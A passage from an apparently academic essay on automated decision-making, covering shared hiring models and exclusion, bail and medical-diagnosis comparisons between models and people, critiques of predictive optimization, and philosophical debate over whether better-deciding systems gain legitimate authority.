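| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 25% |
| 10 | 50% |

The average applicant gets five acceptances in every row of the table. When the employers decide independently, nearly everyone gets a few acceptances. When they all share a model, half the applicants get ten and the other half get none. Most of the harm comes when the last few employers adopt the shared model. If even one employer keeps its own method, the risk that an applicant is rejected everywhere falls by half.

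Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of a whole area of opportunity requires a justification. A single employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but in their view does not wrong the people it turns away, who generally have no right to a sensible hiring policy and can apply elsewhere. If every employer adopts the shoelace rule, the same people lose access to work altogether. An arbitrary rule cannot justify that exclusion, because it doesn't even serve the employer. An accurate rule does serve the employer, but the employer's convenience may be too weak a reason for such a serious harm.

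Machine learning can easily produce shoelace rules, because a model may pick up accidents in its training data. One system seemed able to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans, but it had learned to recognise the word PORTABLE, which the ambulance scanner stamped on its images. If the few graduates of Williams College in a data set happened to be bad employees, a model might reject Williams graduates everywhere and still pass the usual tests of fairness between groups. Creel and Hellman would rather make decisions less uniform than look for every arbitrary rule. They suggest, for example, adding some randomness so that the same people aren't rejected every time.

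According to the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, the law often requires governments to have a rational basis for their decisions because people have no other government to turn to. Private firms mostly escape this duty because people can go to a competitor. If one vendor's model screens applicants for a whole industry, they lose that alternative. The vendor then has something like a government's monopoly but still mostly escapes the duty to have a rational basis for its decisions.

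### How alike the decisions are in practice

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor that scores job applicants on how they play online games, covering 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, about 3 per cent would have got none, given the vendor's average rejection rate of 42 per cent. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got none, also more than chance would produce. The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and found that rejections there followed the pattern of independent decisions.

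This is far from the bottom row of the table, largely because pymetrics usually trained a separate model for each client. When the researchers had pymetrics score about 940 applicants against 495 models, every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of them. But people apply to only a few jobs, and their game results stayed on file for 330 days. Applicants would have needed to submit 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

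Buying models from different vendors may not do much to prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them. In a simulation with real CVs, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been independent. Shared errors may not explain all of these rejections, since some of the CVs may have suited the job badly.

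In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested something close to the ten-employer example by having ten language models from ten providers choose between pairs of invented candidates. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the rival. If each model had chosen by coin flip, about 1 per cent of candidates would have been excluded. The models excluded 5.6 per cent before the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, and 17.3 per cent after it.

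Much of the increase probably came from the finished models judging qualifications better, and so agreeing about who was stronger. Bias also contributed, as the finished models excluded 20.1 per cent of older candidates and 14.5 per cent of younger ones. Human employers also discriminate, but they differ in how much, so an older applicant has some chance of finding one who doesn't.

### Would separate models leave fewer people out?

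*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026) argues that the worry about exclusion rests on a mistake. If there are 100 applicants for 90 jobs, ten people will go without a job whether or not the employers share a model. When they do share one, the first employer hires the top-ranked applicant and the next employer hires the runner-up. In the ten-employer example, more people find work when the models differ because each employer can hire everyone who passes. In reality, switching to different models would not create jobs.

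This is a good objection to the example as an account of unemployment. It has less force for loans, since lenders can often accept everyone who qualifies, and a shared model could then reduce the number of people able to borrow at all. The objection also concerns how many people miss out, not who has the power to choose them. A single model's designer has a large say in who is left jobless, whereas with many models that depends on many separate choices that nobody controls. Hedden and Raghavan see an advantage in a single model, because discrimination is easier to detect when every result comes from one ranking. Outsiders can only detect it this way if they are able to inspect the ranking.

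Sharing a model can also leave employers worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that take turns, in random order, to hire one person each. Each firm can use its own assessors or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's next choice, whereas its own assessors would judge the candidates independently and might spot someone the algorithm had underrated. A firm that adopts the algorithm also tends to leave its rival with weaker candidates, a harm it has no reason to consider.

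Suppose, for example, three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely to come from the assessors, and 0.46 times as likely to come from the algorithm. The assessors put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two hires are together worth 4.47 on average if both firms use the algorithm, and 4.48 if both rely on their own assessors.

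The loss in this example is tiny, and other work suggests that such losses are usually modest. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the total quality of hires is at least half of the best achievable, and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. Employers as a group therefore stand to lose little by sharing a ranking. Kim and colleagues found that the applicants who get jobs may even benefit, because the strongest receive several offers and can choose among them.

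Hedden and Raghavan are more worried that a single system will stop learning. If the first few recruiters happen to scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it and never learn that the person was good. Separate systems have different luck, and in simulations they were collectively better at finding the best option. But when Hedden and Raghavan simulated a single round of hiring, the best hires came from one model that averaged all the separate estimates. The most accurate arrangement may be the most concentrated one, so people who object to concentration can't always argue from accuracy.

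### Does openness disperse power?

If a few organisations hold the data and the models, one remedy is to publish both. Many capable models are already free to download, and some are cheap enough for a small employer, a trade union or a newspaper to run. Bone and colleagues, for example, used a single Nvidia chip to collect more than 120,000 decisions from each model they tested, and their final run took about 24 hours.

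Training a leading model from scratch takes far more computing, which few organisations can pay for. The ten models came from organisations such as Google, Alibaba, IBM and Mistral, which decided what to train and release. People who download a model can adapt it and keep using it even if its maker changes course, so they depend less on the maker than customers of a closed service do. They still depend on richer organisations to build the next model.

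Openness can also make decisions more alike. Creel and Hellman note that cheap public data sets encourage rival firms to train on the same material, and so to accept and reject the same people. All ten models in the study by Bone and colleagues were downloadable, and they still agreed far more than expected by chance. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that 29 models, both open and proprietary, tended to favour women and Black candidates and to penalise disabled ones. Publishing a model lets more people use it, but they all get the same judgments unless they change it. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms create their own data for the later stages of training.

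Openness does more to reduce the one-way knowledge that Zuboff objects to. An applicant with a copy of an employer's model could test how it treats a gap in a CV, but would still have no power over who is hired. Closed systems rarely allow such checks. Bommasani and colleagues could study pymetrics only because the company agreed to provide its data under confidentiality terms and until a fixed date. They recommend that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access.

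AI can also strengthen institutions that are short of staff and expertise. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes it as a technology that enhances the power of whoever uses it. Legislators often rely on lobbyists to turn their aims into legal language. With a trustworthy model under their own control, they could draft bills themselves and consider the views of more constituents. But if their offices use AI mainly to write up what party leaders or interest groups want, legislators give up their power to those groups and leaders. By the end of 2024, a fifth of American state legislative staff reported using AI, and another two-fifths were considering it.

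Much therefore depends on who controls the model. Schneier and Sanders are content for individual judges to choose their own AI tools, but worry about one company's product spreading through the whole judiciary. They also mention that the French government built a model to help parliament consider amendments. The model may well save members time, but they would be relying on a tool built by the government whose bills they are supposed to scrutinise.

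## Do machine learning systems make better decisions than people?

Relying on a few powerful vendors and agencies might be worth it if their models made much better decisions than people do. Statistical formulas have matched or beaten human experts at many kinds of prediction for decades, and language models now often beat doctors at diagnosing patients from written records. There is less evidence that machines make better decisions, because a decision also depends on what someone chose to predict and how they act on the prediction.

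### Formulas against experts

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinical and statistical prediction. Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will reoffend. A psychologist can read the file and form an overall impression, or a clerk can add a point for each previous conviction, subtract one for a steady job, and look up how often people with that total have reoffended. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, calls the first method clinical and the second mechanical. Both methods can use the same information, including an interviewer's opinion of the prisoner, and differ only in how they combine it.

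Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas were almost always at least as accurate as clinicians. Clinicians did better in no more than 5 per cent of the studies, according to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. But the formulas' lead was often modest, averaging about 10 per cent when Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the results in 2000 in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. The formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

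Consistency is a likely reason for the lead. A formula gives the same file the same score every time, while an expert's judgment may vary with mood or with the previous case. This supports using formulas in general, including ones a clerk could work out by hand, rather than machine learning in particular.

### The bail study

Researchers have used bail decisions to compare machine learning with judges. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to jail the defendant until trial, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the records of about 758,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. They call this outcome "crime"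 for short, though they also looked at rearrests.

Comparing the model with judges is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using differences in leniency between judges. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. The model ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk, and the researchers remove the ten riskiest, as if the court had jailed them too. If only 12 of the remaining 80 failed to appear, the model has done better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people. The researchers don't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90 defendants and the court recorded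 whether they appeared.

The method can test a model that jails more people than the lenient judges do, but not one that releases people whom the judges jailed. The researchers therefore assumed that those people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, and checked how much the results depended on this assumption. In the simulation, the model cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime.

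A judge who seems to predict badly may have a different aim, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues also tested for these aims, and found that the model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities. They could not test for every aim a judge might have, such as sparing the parent of a small child.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be higher, but the estimate establishes such mistakes only for a minority of judges. The bail study's gains also depend on courts following the model exactly, and judges who were only shown its scores might not do so.

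### Language models against doctors

More recent comparisons often use a large language model, which is not trained for one particular prediction. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 model on the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two experienced doctors each listed likely diagnoses at three stages, using the information recorded by that point. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess, they mostly said they couldn't tell.

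| Stage | o1 exact or very close | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in the emergency department | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, the model led the better doctor by nine cases out of 76. The two graders gave the same score only 54 per cent of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain. But OpenAI had already replaced o1 with newer models, so the results probably understate what current systems can do.

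One of the researchers, Adam Rodman, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world". The paper more cautiously describes the experiment as a proof of concept. The doctors worked only from text, whereas normally they would also see how distressed the patient was. Emergency staff also often have to decide whom to treat first and whom to admit, which may not require an exact diagnosis.

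Brodeur and colleagues also tested an earlier version of o1 on what to do next for a patient, which is closer to a decision. Its median score was 89 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for doctors using conventional resources, but the test used only five cases. On a set of teaching cases, the model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss.

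Microsoft reported a larger gap in October 2026. In its system, MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors, one of whom looks for flaws in the diagnosis the others favour. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), gives accuracies of about 83 per cent for the system and 36 per cent for the doctors, who were free to look things up, on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Many of these patients would normally see a specialist, so the gap may be much smaller for the complaints that general physicians usually treat.

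In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), four emergency doctors in China worked through 307 real chest-pain cases and scored 33.6 per cent for diagnosis, lower than four of the models tested. The cases came from abroad, and another group of doctors might have scored differently. The models tended to fail by basing the diagnosis on a single test value, whereas emergency doctors start from the patient's history and watch how the results change. In the heart attacks that the models got wrong, they had typically used about one of the three available measurements of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A system can therefore score better than doctors on average and still make mistakes that a competent doctor would avoid.

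### An experiment in a government office

These medical studies measure diagnoses, not whether patients got better. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment with Peru's environmental enforcement agency that measured results directly. Managers assigned cases to some analysts, chosen at random, and an algorithm assigned cases to the others. Replacing the managers reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The managers had used their discretion to match cases to analysts, perhaps drawing on knowledge of their staff that the algorithm did not take into account.

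The experiment also randomly assigned suggested completion dates to some cases. This simple prompt increased timely completion by about 4 points, nearly as much as the automated lists reduced it. The experiment tested only one algorithm at one agency, and a better algorithm might have beaten the managers. But it measured timely completion, which was something the agency wanted.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

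A model can predict its target accurately and still do badly at the goal it is used for. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted how much patients would cost, not how ill they were. Health systems spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

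Suppose a hospital has 200 equally sick patients, 100 in each of two groups, and 100 places in a programme of extra care. Patients in the first group cost £10,000 a year. Those in the second cost £7,000, because they find it harder to get appointments. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank everyone in the first group above everyone in the second, so the first group gets all 100 places. A lottery would have given each group about 50. Making the model more accurate can't help, because its cost predictions are already perfect.

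The result is less extreme if some patients are sicker than others. Suppose costs in the first group are spread evenly from £5,000 to £15,000, depending on how sick people are, and the second group is just as sick but costs 30 per cent less at every level of sickness. The first group gets 68 places and the second gets 32. The cut-off is a predicted cost of about £8,200. To reach it, patients in the second group must be as sick as patients in the first group who cost about £11,800.

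According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure (Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84 per cent). They could make this change because the algorithm had an explicit target that they could identify and replace.

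Replacing cost as the prediction target assumes that the health systems wanted to help the sickest patients. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* raises the possibility that they only wanted to save money. If so, cost was the right target for their purpose, and people should object to the purpose itself, which a more accurate model would have served better.

### The case against predictive optimization

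In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that failures like this are inherent to the method and hard to fix with better engineering. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples of predictive optimization, and examined eight closely, including COMPAS, HireVue's hiring software and the health-cost algorithm. They raised seven objections and found at least partial evidence that each applies to all eight.

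One objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the bail study, and other colleagues had defended prediction with the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the weather, so a forecast is all you need. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not come across any real policy problem like this. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if the student is planning to move to another city, extra tutoring won't help. The college needs to know which students would stay if it tutored them. A decision can also change the outcome that was predicted. Charging a borrower more because of a high predicted risk makes the loan harder to repay.

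Past decisions can distort the data as well. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. Hospitals had been putting these patients in intensive care, where they did well because they got better treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less attention would have put them in danger.

People in jail can't miss court, so a forecast of who would miss it is more useful to a judge than Wang and colleagues allow. But a judge can't learn from that forecast who would come after a reminder, or who would lose a job while in jail. Wang and colleagues argue that predictive tools draw attention away from alternatives such as reminders, because it is easier to predict who will cause trouble than to find out what would prevent it.

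Another objection is that nobody can predict individual lives very well. Some crimes, for example, are committed on impulse. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did. A simple model that used two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137 facts.

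Developers may also overstate how well their systems work. The health-technology company Epic released a tool in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the tool scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so a coin toss would get 0.5. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the tool, but a 2021 study found an AUC of only 0.63.

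Even an accurate figure may not hold in a new place. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for American courts, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its risk thresholds lead courts to jail too many people.

Even perfectly calibrated scores would not treat every group alike. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60 per cent of those a model labels high risk reoffend, as do 10 per cent of those it labels low risk. If 50 people in the first group reoffend and 20 in the second do, the model must have labelled 80 people high risk in the first group and 20 in the second. A label then implies the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but among people who did not reoffend, 64 per cent of the first group were labelled high risk (32 of 50), compared with 10 per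 cent of the second (8 of 80).

These are good reasons to distrust a developer's claims, but some of them apply equally to people. The same arithmetic would apply to a judge whose predictions were as well calibrated as the model's. If COMPAS is no better than untrained people, that is a reason not to buy it, but it doesn't show that judges are any better. Wang and colleagues don't need to show that judges are better, because their main conclusion is about the burden of proof. Critics now have to show that a system does harm. Wang and colleagues want developers to have to show that it doesn't, and to abandon the system if they can't.

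Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they say instead that their concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms". The later wording is easier to defend with evidence about performance, because one can show that a system falls short of the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promised without settling who has the right to decide.

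### Are rules made by people any better?

To show how predictive optimization goes wrong, Wang and colleagues imagine an American state, West Dakota, that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of each applicant's accident risk. The developers train the model on speeding violations because accidents are too rare. Some families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who fail can't find out why. A minimum age is also a crude prediction about individuals, since it keeps careful 15-year-olds off the road and lets reckless 17-year-olds drive. Its advantages are that everyone knows in advance when they will qualify and that families can't change the result by moving.

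Johnson and Zhang, who studied how housing authorities set priorities, compare the two kinds of rule in social policy. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022) describes the usual method, in which policymakers choose a few characteristics that matter, turn measurements such as income into categories, and decide by hand how the categories combine.

One fault of these rules is that the reasons for them are not given. For example, veterans get priority over households with heavy rent burdens, with no explanation. Johnson and Zhang (2019), in *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy*, call this a "transparency paradox". They suggest that such rules may favour groups with more political power. A model that ranked people by their risk of homelessness might help those whom politicians neglect because of stigma, such as people with addictions.

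Another fault is that paperwork keeps some people from getting help they qualify for. When only a few categories of people are eligible, agencies worry about letting in people who aren't, so they demand a lot of proof, which some eligible people lack the time or knowledge to provide. Johnson and Zhang found this among parents trying to get school districts to certify that a child had a disability. With a model, agencies could use records that the government already holds and require less proof from applicants.

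Some public agencies hardly have a rule for deciding whom to help first. Zhang and Johnson (2023), in *Hierarchies in the Decentralized Welfare State*, studied how local agencies ration housing vouchers, which help poor tenants pay their rent. Many set no explicit priorities, so someone who applied first or won a lottery could get a voucher ahead of someone in greater need.

Johnson and Zhang make a strong case that rules made by people are not safer by default, but their case for replacing those rules with predictions is weaker. The people most likely to become homeless are not necessarily those whom a housing voucher would help most, since some may need treatment for an addiction before they can keep a home. Government records are also incomplete. A tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to screen reports of child maltreatment draws on data about public services, so it misses families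 who can pay for private therapy. Wang and colleagues add that agencies could test their existing rules, and that simple formulas, which clerks can apply by hand, are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks.

The two sides have since found some common ground. Zhang and all four critics of predictive optimization, with 30 others, wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* argues that an automated decision system is a change of policy and that researchers should study its effects as such. For housing vouchers, this would mean comparing how many applicants end up with a stable home under the old and new priorities, much as the Peruvian experiment compared how many cases analysts finished on time.

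## If a system decides better, does that give it a right to decide?

Suppose a system makes better decisions than the people it replaces, judged by what matters rather than by a convenient target. Philosophers have long debated whether human experts should decide because they have better judgment, and the same question applies to the system. Their arguments suggest that better judgment can give people a good reason to follow directions, but that a right to give those directions requires something more. Machine learning systems rarely meet that further requirement when the people affected cannot refuse.

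### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential defence of the inference from deciding better to having a right to decide. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had argued that nothing could, because every rational person has a duty to act on their own assessment of right and wrong. Raz replied that insisting on this can be immoral, since people sometimes act worse when they work everything out for themselves.

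Raz's service conception of authority combines three claims. Under the normal justification thesis, person A normally has authority over person B if B is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to B by treating A's directives as binding. Under the dependence thesis, A should base those directives on the same reasons. For example, people already have reason to pay a fair share towards the common good, and a tax authority can work out what that share is.

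Under the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces some of a person's own reasons, so the person should not weigh it alongside those reasons. A taxpayer who averaged their tax bill with their own estimate of a fair share would be counting the same considerations twice.

Authority of this kind varies from person to person. A safety rule may bind an ordinary motorist but not a mechanic who knows better, which is why Raz doubts that states have all the authority they claim. It also does not extend to choices that are more important to make for oneself than to get right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could choose better friends for a man than he would choose for himself.

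This theory seems to suit machine learning well. It doesn't require anyone's consent, and it bases authority on performance, which developers can often measure.

### Whose reasons does the system track?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, the Canadian legal scholar Hugo Cyr applies Raz's theses to government algorithms and asks, "What is the system trained to optimise?" The dependence thesis requires directives to reflect the reasons of the people who must obey them, but developers usually train a model on a target the decision-maker chose for its own purposes.

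A decision can rest on reasons that a person shares even when it goes against their interests. Raz's example is a soldier, who has reason to put the country's defence above personal safety, and whose commander may give orders on that basis. Similarly, benefit claimants have reason not to take money they aren't owed, so a model that identified real fraud would reflect a reason they share. A model that minimised the department's spending would reflect only the department's reasons, and a job applicant has even less reason to want hiring software to maximise the employer's profits.

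Even when its purpose is sound, a system can miss the relevant reasons because of coding mistakes, gaps in its data or coincidental patterns. Cyr adds that the system's designers may put the facts in the wrong legal category. Because officials try to treat like cases alike, an early mistake can spread to every similar case.

Raz's theory is also hard to apply to decisions about people because it is about directives, which tell someone what to do. The fraud model gives no guidance to a claimant whose advance is refused. It does guide the official, who has a duty to look for fraud and may do it badly without help. So the model could have authority in Raz's sense over officials but not over claimants, and the refusal would still need some other justification.

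### A dose and a parole decision

A patient who takes a blood thinner might choose to have a tool calculate the dose. Too little of the drug risks a clot and too much risks bleeding. The patient and everyone involved in designing the tool want to avoid both. Regular blood tests show how well each dose worked. If the results are poor, the patient can go back to the doctor's estimates.

The tool seems to satisfy all of Raz's theses. But David Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that even a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, not expertise. If that is correct, a more accurate tool has no right to set the dose for a patient who would rather have the doctor do it.

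A parole board might refuse to release any prisoner whose predicted risk of reoffending is above a threshold. The prisoner may agree that reoffending is wrong, but the model doesn't help the prisoner avoid it. The board uses the score to keep the prisoner in a cell, and the prisoner can't choose a different model or do without one.

The model's record is also harder to check. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) observes that when a judge detains a defendant because of a predicted rearrest, there may be no outcome to check the prediction against. It also argues that power exercised through computing systems often lacks empirical verification, trust and aligned interests, all of which the dosing tool can have. Researchers can sometimes supply the missing evidence, as the New York bail study did by comparing lenient and strict judges. Such evidence might persuade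 a prisoner that the model is accurate, but the prisoner would still have no choice.

*Functional and Existential Authorities* (Cyr, 2015) raises a more basic objection. Raz holds that authorities should help people act on reasons they already have, but some of those reasons exist only because the authority does. If the state imprisoned nobody, nobody would need to know how a prisoner ought to behave. Cyr doubts that an authority can justify itself by helping to solve a problem it created. The state may have had good grounds for imprisoning someone, such as a conviction after a fair trial, but then its power over the prisoner is justified by the conviction rather than by the accuracy of the parole model.

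### Can the output replace a person's own judgment?

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the view that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons for a belief "AI preemptionism". The main argument for this view is the system's track record. Suppose a system and a doctor each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, one per patient. The system gets 90 right, the doctor gets 70 right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 patients, and the system will be right on 27 of them. If the doctor overrules the system in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, correct answers fall from 90 to 80.

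But suppose that in eight of the disagreements the doctor has information that the system lacks, such as the patient's recent trip abroad, and is right about six of those eight patients. A doctor who overrules the system only in these cases will get 94 answers right. So following the system every time is best only for someone who can't tell when it is likely to be wrong.

Lange proposes that users should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

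- the question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, users should defer to the system. Lange presents this as a way of adding the system's output to the user's own evidence, though in practice it is close to pre-emption with exceptions. The exceptions still matter because users have to keep thinking to notice them. Lange expects few current systems to meet the conditions for this deference easily, but thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

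Cyr argues that any such checking makes the authority unnecessary. To find out whether an authority deserves obedience, people have to examine the reasons behind its directives, and once they have done that, they can act on their own conclusions. A caseworker who must check every score for errors would have the same problem. The caseworker would either have to rework each case, in which case the score has not replaced their own judgment, or take the score on faith.

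This is too pessimistic, because people can check a record without redoing the work. After six months of blood tests, a patient can know that a dosing tool is reliable without being able to calculate a dose. Raz answered a related worry by saying that people should depart from a rule only in clear cases, which they can often spot without deliberating about every case. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that we are likely to do better with an automatic habit of obeying the state, which we can break when necessary, than by excluding our own reasons altogether.

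A habit like this would probably be enough for most uses of a good system, and no one would have to treat the output as binding. But people may stop noticing the clear cases. Cyr warns that automation can make people complacent and erode their skills. People may also form the habit without a record to support it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that people seem to treat chatbot text as authoritative, although it varies in how faithfully it represents its subject.

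### Expert advice and the duty to obey

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's theory treats some good advice as if it were authority. In a passage quoted in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011), he imagines having good reason to save for retirement and doing best by simply following a financial expert's directives. If he ignores her, he may be foolish, but he hasn't disobeyed anyone, because her expertise qualifies her to advise him without giving her the standing to give him orders. An app that managed pensions better than any human adviser would also lack that standing.

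Raz agreed that the expert has no authority over Darwall's actions, but denied that she meets the normal justification thesis. Once she has told him which fund is best, he knows it too, so she no longer knows better than he does. Her advice is also conditional, because it applies only if he decides to invest. McBride reconstructs the principle behind this reply as follows. If an instruction merely passes on the expert's knowledge, and the recipient can know that the expert knows better, then the instruction removes the advantage that authority was supposed to rest on. A rule about which side of the road to drive on is different, because there was no right side to know until someone made the rule.

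This reply protects Raz's theory, but it leaves machine learning systems with little authority. Most of them produce predictions, which provide information, so even a very accurate risk score would have only the kind of authority a weather forecaster has.

Raz also replied that a person can have a duty to obey without anyone having a right to their obedience. Darwall thinks this is impossible, because someone who has a duty must be accountable to somebody for it. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall objects that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind". It may be useful to treat someone as an authority, but that doesn't make them one, just as finding a belief comforting doesn't make it true.

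The philosopher Thomas Christiano supports this with an example adapted from Bernard Williams. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would run it worse than any other candidate. Following their orders is George's best way to slow production, so the normal justification thesis seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over him, which few people would accept. The philosopher Nathan Adams suggests adding that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with changing other people's duties. It is hard to see how a risk model could recognise that responsibility, so on Adams's view the agency or firm using the model would have to.

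### Why knowing best does not make someone the boss

Epistocracy is rule by those who know most. Estlund coined the term in order to argue against it, and Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the argument that Estlund wants to resist. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure people used to make them.
2. Some people are better than others at telling which decisions these are.
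3. If some people are better at telling, they should have authority over the rest.
4. So those people should rule.

Estlund accepts the first two steps. Anyone who thinks that a government has made a mistake accepts the first, and most of us think that some people's political judgment is much worse than others'. Estlund calls the third step the expert/boss fallacy. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan.

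Estlund thinks that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to make and enforce laws. If it did, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholicism was correct, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would need to decide. He thinks this is clearly wrong, and that replacing Catholics with economists doesn't improve the argument. The same objection applies to the claim that a model has a right to rule because it decides better.

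Estlund argues that a justification for political authority has to be acceptable to all qualified points of view. A point of view can be mistaken and still qualify, but not if it is crazy or vicious, like the belief that one's own race should rule the others. So even if the pope has "a pipeline to God's will", nobody may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

Claims to political expertise fail this test because reasonable people can doubt them. If college graduates had more votes, for example, a citizen might worry that graduates share some bias. Researchers can correct for race, class, gender and religion, but there may be another bias that nobody has thought of. For Estlund, it is enough that a reasonable person could suspect such a bias, whether or not it exists. A model that treats all the known groups evenly is open to the same suspicion.

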